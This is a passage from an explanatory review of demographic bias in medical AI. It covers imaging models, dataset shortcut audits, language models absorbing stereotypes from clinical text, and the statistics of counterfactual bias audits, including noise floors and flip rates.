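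A separate test used 39,053 X-rays from Spain and 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The gap in miss rates between women and men was over 5 percentage points for 31 findings and reached 24.1 points for multiple nodules. Between adults under 40 and those over 80, the gap was over 20 points for 45 findings. It was 100 points for a breathing tube in the neck, but only 163 images showed one, so that gap could depend on a handful of young patients.

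Yang and colleagues also asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, to guess the age, sex and race of patients from 480 X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier using CheXzero's features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and women with an AUC of 0.92. The comparison favoured the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice. Still, the result confirms that a model can encode race without being trained to. Models don't have to show wider gaps than doctors do, and one that learned from patients' own reports of knee pain reduced a racial gap.

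### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope and do not expect to learn a patient's race from the tissue. Healthcare in Europe reports that a Harvard team found demographic bias in AI models that read slides of such tissue. Senior author Kun-Hsing Yu said the result surprised the team because reading demographics from a slide is considered a "mission impossible" for a human.

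*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes models that distinguish types of lung cancer less accurately in African American patients, and links the gap to imbalanced data. The Harvard team's correction, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to produce similar features for slides with the same diagnosis and different features for slides with different diagnoses. According to the review, it reduced disparities by 88.5% in the best case. The X-ray results are a reason to test it at other hospitals before relying on it.

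### Finding risky shortcuts before training

Most of this research tests finished models for bias. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed a method, G-AUDIT, that examines the dataset first. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how much it reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover it from the image. An attribute needs both to become a dangerous shortcut, because a model cannot use an attribute that leaves no trace in the image, and using one unrelated to the label does not improve its predictions.

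The researchers applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

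The three riskiest attributes are properties of the image rather than the patient. Image size, for example, can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image, and some clinics see more cancer than others. Drenkow and colleagues had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the models were detecting traces that remained after resizing. By adding an artificial attribute to the data, the researchers estimated that a model relying on shortcuts this useful could lose about 0.2 of its AUC in the worst case.

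The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives examples of such shortcuts affecting patients. One skin model had learned to associate doctors' pen marks with cancer, and it produced 40% more false positives when marks were present. Rulers cause a similar problem because cancer clinics often photograph a growing lesion beside one. Mathias Unberath of the Johns Hopkins team describes a patient who takes a photograph with a phone and no ruler. A model that relied on rulers and good cameras could underestimate that patient's risk. This becomes a disparity between groups if poorer patients are more likely to use a phone instead of a specialist clinic.

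### Skin images

The zero for skin colour in the table means that skin colour did not help to predict malignancy in ISIC 2019, so a model trained on that dataset would gain no accuracy from using it as a shortcut. The model could still be worse at recognising cancer on dark skin because it was trained on few examples.

The more common complaint about skin data is that it contains too few images of some groups. Dermatologists often classify skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* (2026) notes that many skin-cancer datasets consist mostly of images of types I to III, which raises the risk of wrong or late diagnoses for people with types IV to VI. According to heise online, models recognise skin diseases less reliably in people with darker skin and in young people, and the training data contains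 far fewer images of both groups. The Decoder's *Doctors benefit from AI help* reports that doctors become more accurate when they use a skin model, but remain less accurate on darker skin than on lighter skin.

The most direct remedy is to add images of the patients missing from the training data, which developers can either collect or generate. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence generates them in its MedGenAI project, which heise online saw at a trade fair in April 2026. The project uses AI to create images of skin cancer and other conditions for training diagnostic models. Generating images is quick and avoids some privacy problems, but the generator also has to learn what a disease looks like on dark skin. If it has only a few real examples, it may produce many variations on them and miss forms of the disease that those examples do not show.

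Collecting images locally also captures diseases that are rare where most existing datasets come from. King's Health Partners (2026) describes SkincAIr, a project in which King's College London and African collaborators are developing a smartphone app for neglected tropical skin diseases in sub-Saharan Africa. Adding images of darker skin to a European cancer dataset would not make it suitable for training this app, because the app has to recognise different diseases.

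Changes to training can help even without new images. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) summarises work by Yupeng Zhang and colleagues on a method that makes a model's certainty about a diagnosis more similar across patient groups. The method needs demographic data during training but not when a clinic uses the model. On 10,015 skin images, the gap in sensitivity between groups fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. On 10,000 photographs of the back of the eye used in glaucoma screening, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31 and the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72.

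These results show that greater fairness need not reduce overall accuracy. But even when a model's AUC looks excellent, a gap of 0.26 could still mean that it detects 90% of cancers in one group and 64% in another.

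## How language models absorb social assumptions from medical text

Large language models learn from text, and medical text contains many statements about groups of patients, some of them outdated or false. After training, a model's output also depends on the text it is given. In a hospital, that includes notes in which clinicians have described some patients more sympathetically than others.

### Textbooks, notes and human ratings

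Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which favours likely continuations over true ones. If most pages about kidney function describe a multiplier for Black patients, the model will learn to supply it. The race-free kidney equation dates only from 2021, and older textbooks and web pages remain in circulation, which puts the correction at a disadvantage. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to infer from a model's output that it absorbed an assumption this way.

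Clinical notes are private, so general-purpose models probably see few of them in training, but some specialised models are trained on them. ClinicalBERT, released in 2019, learned from notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reports that "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in White patients'. Black patients may have turned down more care, or clinicians may have described the same behaviour differently. A model trained on the notes could learn the association in either case.

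General-purpose models also receive notes as input when a clinician asks for a summary or a recommendation. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that clinicians copy old notes forward, so a judgmental phrase can stay in a patient's record for years.

After the initial training, developers have people rate the model's answers and train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Raters could pass on assumptions they share, but there is better evidence that this step fails to remove assumptions the model has already learned. Soetan cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models trained this way still made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A model that never makes an offensive statement may therefore still produce decisions based on stereotypes.

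### Race-based claims and stereotyped patients

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots, including GPT-4, nine questions on subjects such as kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness. They asked each question five times. All four chatbots repeated race-based medical claims in some of their answers. The answers varied between runs, so a doctor who asked a question only once might have received a correct answer.

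Stereotypes are harder to spot than a false statement about kidneys because they show up only across many answers. In 2024 Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write patient cases for 18 conditions and compared the invented patients with US figures on who has each disease. The cases as a whole were badly skewed, even though each one could be medically plausible.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test at Flinders University in Australia. They used two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of the 18 conditions, 36,000 in all. The researchers counted a condition as misrepresented if any group's share of the cases differed from its share of real patients by more than 20 percentage points.

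| | GPT-4 (2024 study) | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions misrepresented by race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions misrepresented by gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients (percentage points) | 15 | 44 | 31 |

The newer models were no better than GPT-4 on race, and o3-mini was only slightly better on gender. GPT-4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all overrepresented Black patients in cases of conditions such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" used to justify the choice of patient, without any figures. They suggest that reasoning may strengthen a stereotype by stating it explicitly. That is plausible, but 20 traces is a small sample, and the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, not from a rerun with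 the same prompts. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* found some progress between two earlier models, GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o. Men made up 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 generated, but are only about half of real patients. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o over-represented men in 11, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four.

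None of these tests measured harm to a patient. The skew may matter little to a doctor who wants one typical teaching case, but it matters more when developers use a model to produce synthetic records in bulk. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* examined seven models that wrote such records for 20 diseases and found racial bias in all seven. Most over-represented Black patients by more than 10 points in HIV, high blood pressure and pre-eclampsia. A diagnostic model trained on these records could underestimate the likelihood of these diseases in everyone else.

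### How a note's wording changes a recommendation

Clinicians' notes sometimes cast doubt on patients, blame them or belittle them. "Is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" reports the same symptom as "still has 10/10 pain", but implies that the patient is exaggerating. In earlier experiments, doctors who read stigmatising notes treated the patient less aggressively than doctors who read neutral ones.

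In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models react in the same way. Clinical experts wrote neutral cases for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then made versions with up to 21 stigmatising phrases but the same vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers also varied each patient's name, age, gender and race, which gave 1,920 prompts per condition for each of nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

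Each model chose among four treatment plans, scored 0 for the least responsive, 50 for each of the two intermediate plans and 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine models shifted towards less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence was enough to produce a significant shift, and more sentences produced larger ones. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's demographic details.

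Doubt about symptoms lowered treatment scores the most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no laboratory test confirms it and a model has little evidence besides the patient's account. Sickle cell disease was the least affected.

The scores measure a change in treatment, which isn't always an error. In the sickle cell case, the top-scoring plan was the largest dose of a strong opioid, and a cautious doctor might reasonably choose less. Some of the paired phrases also differ slightly in content. In one pair, the neutral note says that a patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, and the stigmatising one says he "frequently overuses" it. Huang and colleagues conclude that models "exacerbate" human bias, but they didn't give the cases to any doctors, so the study cannot show whether the models react more strongly than people do.

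### Emergency patients whose outcomes were known

*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how a team at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested three open-source models on triage decisions. The researchers took emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked the models which patient should have priority and counted the one who deteriorated as the right answer. With neutral clinical information, all three models did much better than chance at picking that patient.

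The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). A history of frequent emergency visits caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

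These percentages are the highest among the combinations tested, and results varied widely between models. Frequent visits may also help predict whether a patient will get worse. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, ranking them lower would be right on average, though wrong for the patients in this test, all of whom got worse. A hospital would need to know how often information about frequent visits improves a model's choice and how often it worsens it.

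The team also found that stigmatising descriptions caused more harmful switches than neutral ones every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of the paired descriptions state different facts, although Alexander calls them two ways of phrasing the same idea. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day is at risk of overdose and infection, so the second description should, if anything, raise the patient's priority. The result therefore looks worse for the models than an effect of tone alone would, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of wording alone.

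A model can ignore a patient's stated race and still disadvantage a racial group if it reacts to phrases that clinicians use more often about that group. In the Boston notes that Soetan examined, "refusing" appeared 6.2 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 1.7 times for White patients. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect descriptors of patients, each with a positive and a negative wording, and found that they led to discrimination in emergency triage. Tests that change only a patient's stated race or sex would miss this bias.

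### Removing the wording first

A hospital could try to have stigmatising notes rewritten in neutral language before a model uses them. Huang and colleagues tested this by having models rewrite the stigmatising cases and then choose a treatment based on their own versions. This worked less well than having the models reason more before answering. The extra reasoning reduced the bias but did not remove it. The researchers tried both remedies only on the most biased model for each condition, so other models might do better.

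General-purpose models are poor at recognising stigmatising language. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) describes a test in which the largest model caught 94% of stigmatising text but also wrongly flagged 53% of neutral text. The smallest wrongly flagged only 0.3% of neutral text but caught just 2% of stigmatising text. If 100 of 1,000 passages were stigmatising, the largest model would flag 94 of them along with 477 neutral ones, and a clinician would soon stop reading the flags. All the models improved when the researchers gave them an example.

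Training for the specific task helps much more. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports 97.2% accuracy for a small Llama 3 model that researchers trained on labelled intensive-care notes, and 97.9% on notes from another health system. But if a doctor doubted a patient's pain and did not examine the patient properly, detecting or rewording the stigmatizing phrase will not supply the missing findings.

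### Summaries that describe men and women differently

A model can also introduce a difference that was not in the original record. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), using real case notes from 617 people who received adult social care from a London council. Rickman made a copy of each record with the person's gender swapped, had several models summarise both versions, and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries.

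Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often in summaries about men, and more often left out similar needs or described them in milder terms in summaries about women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on the same records. Councils allocate care according to need, so a social worker who relied on Gemma's summaries might offer a woman less help than a man with the same record, though the study did not follow any such decisions. Because Llama 3 did not show this bias, a council could avoid much of the problem by testing models before buying one.

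Deleting gender from a record may not prevent bias, because models can guess it from other details. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues took information such as occupation, marital status and smoking from 958 French hospital records and removed the grammatical signs of gender. Nine models then rated each patient from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain. Most models associated manual work with men, and office and service jobs with women. Smoking and drinking also shifted several models' ratings towards male.

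The study's bias score counts any confident guess, right or wrong, so it includes correct guesses that are not medical errors, such as that a builder is probably a man. But Llama 3.1 8B confidently and consistently guessed "male" although 48% of the patients were women. Three models adapted for medicine were slightly more biased than the general models they were based on, so specialised training had not removed the stereotypes. The researchers also gave 100 of the records to nine people at a French university. Five relied on stereotypes much as the models did, and four mostly stayed neutral.

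### Typing, tone and medical advice

Patients word their own messages to a chatbot or a clinic's messaging system. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They added typing errors and extra spaces, made the language more hesitant or more dramatic, and changed or removed indications of gender. Four models then recommended whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or have further tests.

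The alterations made the models about 7 to 9% more likely to advise self-care at home. Slang and dramatic language had the greatest effect. Such advice can harm people with a serious illness if it keeps them from seeing a doctor. People with limited English, little experience of computers or severe anxiety are more likely to write in these ways, so they could get worse advice from a model that had no other information about them.

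The models were also less accurate for women, even after the researchers removed the gender markers. The models may have inferred gender from the remaining text, as they did from French patients' occupations. Women's messages may also have described conditions that were harder to assess, which could lower accuracy even if the models did not infer gender.

### Does a model copy a bias or enlarge it?

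A model can exaggerate a pattern even if its training text describes the pattern accurately. Suppose 60% of the written cases of a disease concern women. A model that always generated the most typical patient would make every invented patient female, instead of matching the 60% in the text. Docking and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because both reasoning models over-represented whichever gender was more common among real patients.

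Disease statistics alone cannot show whether a model exaggerates the bias in its training text or only reproduces it. Textbooks may already overrepresent Black patients among sarcoidosis cases, and a model that reproduced that proportion would also look biased when compared with real patients. Researchers need the training text to tell which is happening. ClinicalBERT is useful for this because they can obtain the hospital notes it was trained on.

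Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes and inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male", then hid one word, such as "agitated", and recorded the probability that ClinicalBERT assigned to it. If the model gave the word a higher probability for Black women than for White men, Soetan checked whether the word was also more common in Black patients' notes. Soetan counted a difference in the same direction as a reflection of the data and one in the opposite direction as "amplification", meaning a bias the model had generated itself.

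By this measure, 21 of the 32 significant differences were in the opposite direction from those in the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. For example, the notes used "requested" nearly twice as often for Black patients as for White patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black men and women than for White men. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from the model and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

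Soetan's test does not measure whether a model enlarges a disparity already in the notes. If the notes used "refused" twice as often for Black patients and a model made the word four times as likely, the test would count that as reflection. A reversal could also come from text outside the notes, because ClinicalBERT started from BERT, which had already learned from general writing. A phrase such as "Black male" may be rare in these notes, as Soetan acknowledges, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles an ordinary record.

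The word counts are also very small. The published rates for Black patients are all multiples of about 0.77 per 10,000 words, which suggests that 0.77 is one occurrence. If so, "agitated" appeared only six times in their notes, and with five occurrences the model's result would have matched the notes instead of contradicting them. The paper's tables list 17 of the 32 differences, and 13 of those contradict the published rates. Seven of these 13 contradictions would reverse if a single count changed by one. The results for "refused", "requested" and "declined" are more robust and suggest that the model was not simply copying word frequencies from the notes.

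Word probabilities may also be a poor guide to what happens to patients. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, describes work by Xie and colleagues, who found little bias in ClinicalBERT itself but demographic disparities when they applied it to real patient data.

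## Testing whether a language model treats patients differently

In a counterfactual audit, researchers give a model the same case several times and change only the patient's identity. Since the medical facts stay the same, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the way the prompt describes the patient. The method is inexpensive, does not affect real patients' care, and works on commercial models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers using it have found large differences, small ones and none. The results vary partly because the models differ and partly because researchers build and analyse the audits differently.

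### The steps of an audit

Researchers begin with a set of cases, which they write themselves, take from exams or adapt from hospital records. Some cases already contain the answer that the model is supposed to work out. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, first tried emergency cases that stated the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. The four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their responses, so the test was unlikely to reveal bias in how they judge pain. The researchers then replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing.

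Next, testers vary the patient's identity, either by stating it ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or by implying it with a name such as Lakisha Washington. Labels are unambiguous, but developers train models to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race, so tests that use labels may miss a bias that appears in ordinary use. Names are closer to what real records contain, but they also suggest a person's age, class and region.

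One name can distort a whole audit. In Young and Matthews's audit, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly lower for White men than for every other group, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names. On a ten-point scale, other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have suggested a small bias against White men in general.

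The researchers then run every version through the model and compare the pair of answers for each case. Language models choose their words partly at random, so where possible both runs use the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. A good audit also counts the flips in each direction, for example how often the model rates the Black patient as more urgent and how often the White patient.

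### Separating bias from random variation

A model may also change its decision when the prompt stays the same. How often this happens is called the noise floor, and a flip rate means little without it. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it by running 16 invented cases up to ten times each. Their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a different decision in 8.7% of comparisons between identical prompts. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

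Suppose an audit of 100 cases finds a flip rate of 12% and a noise floor of 9%. Twelve decisions changed, but about nine would have changed anyway, and chance could easily produce the other three. If six flips favoured each group, there is no sign of bias. The evidence of bias is much stronger if the Black patient was rated more urgent in 11 of the 12, because random flips would split at least that unevenly only about six times in 1,000.

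The flip rate is also a poor detector of small biases. Suppose a model admits a patient to hospital with probability p in one version of a case and q in the other. The expected flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)².

If p is 50% and q is 60%, the two noise floors average 49% and the flip rate is 50%. Ten more admissions per 100 patients put the flip rate only one point above the average noise floor. A flip rate at or below the noise floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair, and Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the flips instead.

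Their own pilot shows how easily an auditor could go wrong. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which looks alarming until one learns that leaving the description alone changed 5 of 24. (The team had accidentally reworded one prompt, which affected both counts.)

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports a flip rate of 20.3%, the share of answers that changed when a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" was put in front of an exam question. This figure needs similar caution because it combines any effect of race with random variation and the effect of adding a phrase that sometimes made no sense, as in a question about a newborn.

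### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the best-known audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models judged how urgent each case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental-health assessment.

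UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models more often directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment. Models were also more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models made mental-health recommendations for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

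An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on individual models. It used 500 cases, 23 identities and the same number of models as the later version. The table shows some of its larger changes compared with a patient who had no label.

| Decision | Patient and model | Change |
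|---|---|---|
| Urgent triage | Black or Native American, Llama 3.1 70B | +2.7% |
| Urgent triage | Unhoused, Gemma 2 9B | +3.0% |
| More advanced tests | High-income, Qwen2 72B | +7.4% |
| Hospital admission or closer care | Unhoused, Phi-3.5-mini | +13.6% |
| Mental-health assessment | Transgender man, GPT-4o | +40.6% |
| Mental-health assessment | Unhoused, GPT-4o | +73.3% |
| Mental-health assessment | Arab, Phi-3.5-mini | −8.2% |

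The effects on triage were small and statistically significant in only two of the nine models. The early version counted any result with a p-value below 0.05 as significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Comparing 23 identities on four questions in nine models makes 828 comparisons, and about 41 of them would fall below that threshold by chance even if the models treated every identity the same. The mental-health results are too strong to dismiss as chance. The published study corrected for the number of comparisons and still found the same main patterns.

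Random variation is also unlikely to explain these results, because Omar's team compared averages over many cases, where random changes in the answers mostly cancel out.

Medical reasons could explain different treatment more easily for some labels than for others. A doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient who has nowhere to recover, or ask about mental health because homelessness and mental illness often occur together. It is much harder to justify ordering a mental-health assessment for a patient with a physical complaint because they are bisexual, or ordering a scan because a patient is rich. According to UCSF, the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

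### The pain audit

Doctors in the United States have often given Black patients less treatment for pain than White patients, so pain is an obvious place to look for inherited bias. After first testing four models, Young and Matthews ran a larger audit in November 2026 of 17 models in 24 configurations, with some models tested at different reasoning settings or numerical precisions. They used six emergency cases they had prepared and 50 written by a clinician, and varied the patient's race and sex across four races and two sexes. The models gave 58,080 responses in total.

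The researchers made 1,386 comparisons of pain ratings and opioid decisions, each between one identity and a White man on the same case. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. When they corrected within each configuration separately, which is a weaker safeguard against false positives, six differences were significant, all favouring Black patients. Four were differences in pain ratings of 0.15 to 0.17 points out of ten, too small to matter to a patient. The other two came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered Black men and women an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than it did White men. A gap that size would matter if it were real, but it appeared in only one configuration and only with explicit labels.

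The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. On the clinician's 50 cases, one model recommended the higher opioid dose for a White man in 6% of responses and another in 93%. The same Gemma 3 model recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often through an online service than on the researchers' own computer, where it ran at lower precision and with different software. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of the same model run in another setting.

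### Why "no difference detected" is weaker than "no difference"

An audit can miss a real difference because it has too few cases or because the model's answers vary too much. Suppose a model recommends opioids for 50% of the patients in each of two groups, but the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 20 percentage points. The model could still be recommending opioids far less often for one group. To show that two groups get practically equal treatment, researchers have to choose the largest gap they would regard as harmless and show that the data rule out a larger one.

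Young and Matthews convincingly ruled out large differences in pain ratings. Every difference was within one point out of ten, and all but one of the 238 differences on the clinician-written cases were within a quarter of a point. Their bounds on opioid decisions were looser. The first four models answered only six cases, and Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. That is wider than some gaps in human care, such as the 11-point gap between men and women in one emergency study they cite. On the 50 clinician-written cases, most differences in opioid offers were within 10 points, and all were within 16.

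The cases were also fairly easy. An opioid was the reference answer in all 50, and nine of the 17 configurations that answered them offered one to White men at least 95% of the time. If bias affects close calls most, these cases would tend to miss it. One small model, Llama 3.2, gave each of the six emergency cases a pain rating that stayed the same whatever the patient's identity, but that is weak evidence of how it would treat patients in less familiar situations.

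### Teams of models on real emergency cases

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes bias. They took 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of US hospital records, and inserted a race into each patient's description. Five copies of a model first answered alone, then saw some or all of each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their views into one decision. The researchers tested five models with four patterns of communication, for a total of 20 combinations.

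Before any discussion, switching the patient from White to Black changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Those rates are no higher than many noise floors, but most of the changes in Llama (99 of 110) and Qwen3 (80 of 105) gave the Black patient the more urgent level. These counts come from repeated runs of the same 120 cases, so a few cases may account for many of the changes.

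After discussion, all 20 combinations still gave Black patients more urgent triage than White patients on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level on the five-level scale. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving five patients in every 100 up by one level. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times. The gap favoured Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three. They report no significance tests, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be random variation. In most combinations, Hispanic and Asian patients also got slightly more urgent triage than White patients.

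A clinician reading the output would have had trouble noticing the bias. In a rerun, the researchers asked two of the models to explain their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations for the diverging decisions mentioned race. Discussion is also a weak remedy for a bias that every member of a group shares, because it mainly removes dissenting views.

### What reduces the differences

Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. In the *Nature Medicine* study, UCSF reports, prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases. Wang and colleagues instructed the model at the final step of each team to ignore demographics, and the gap barely changed. Hiding the patient's race from that model did no better, because the triage levels it received from the team already reflected race. When the researchers instead warned every member of the team about stereotypes and instructed it to set them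 aside, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, it rose from 0.033 to 0.078 of a triage level. The warning may have drawn the models' attention to race, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

Giving each member of the team a different version of the patient worked better. One member was told the patient was White, three others were told Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth was told no race. When all five could read each other's answers, the gap between the members given a Black patient and those given a White one was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary teams' decisions. In a chain, where each member read only one other's answer, the method was unreliable and made the gap larger in three of the five models.

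Those percentages measure disagreement within the team, not a difference in care. The team gets the same five versions whatever the patient's race, so changing the label can't alter how it reaches its decision. Removing race from what every member sees has the same effect and is much simpler. In this study, it left accuracy about the same. Neither method deals with clues elsewhere in the record, such as an occupation or a clinician's stigmatising description. Removing identity can also remove medically relevant information, as it can with image models.

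Running a model several times and taking the majority decision reduces noise, but it can enlarge a bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a vote over five runs cut their main model's noise floor by 39%. If a model would admit one group 50% of the time and another 60%, a majority vote over five runs would admit them 50% and 68% of the time. The gap would grow from 10 points to 18, although voting shrinks the gap when both rates are low.

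### Why audits reach different results

The table compares four audits on the question they share, which is how a model treats Black patients compared with White or unlabelled ones.

| Audit | Decision | Identity given by | Result for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Triage, tests, treatment, mental health | Label | More urgent care |
| Lee and colleagues | Triage | Label | Depends on the model |
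| Young and Matthews | Pain rating, opioids | Label or name | No difference after full correction |
| Wang and colleagues | Triage | Label | Slightly more urgent care |

Newer models may be fairer on some tasks, but not on all. Young and Matthews cite a 2021 study in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently according to race and gender, and a later one in which GPT-4 and Gemini did not. However, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the emergency audit with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

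The task matters because some decisions leave more room for assumptions about the patient. A broken thigh bone largely determines a pain rating, but the need for a mental-health assessment is open to interpretation when the case describes only a physical complaint. In an earlier audit that swapped patients' gender in emergency triage, Young and Matthews found flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8%. Bellibatlu and colleagues list this audit among those without a noise floor, so some of the flips may be random.

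Two cues for the same group can also produce different results. In the pain audit, most configurations rated Black patients' pain very slightly higher than White patients', but this tendency was weaker with names than with labels. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for one group changed both the size and the direction of the apparent bias.

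Small changes to the prompt can also change how much a model's ratings differ by race. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) gave several models 12 versions of each emergency case, covering six races and two sexes. GPT-4o-mini rated Black men 0.46 of a triage level more urgent than White men. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, the gap fell to 0.16. Gemini 2.0 and o3-mini showed no significant difference by race or sex on the same cases.

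Studies also differ in their power to detect an effect. Omar's team used 1,000 cases, and in the earlier version the models' combined urgency score for Black patients rose by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An audit with 50 cases would probably miss an effect that small, so the two large studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. When these audits found that labelling a patient Black had an overall effect, it was usually towards more care. Biases that reduce care show up more clearly when patients are described as having a low income or in stigmatising terms, which most audits of race labels leave out.

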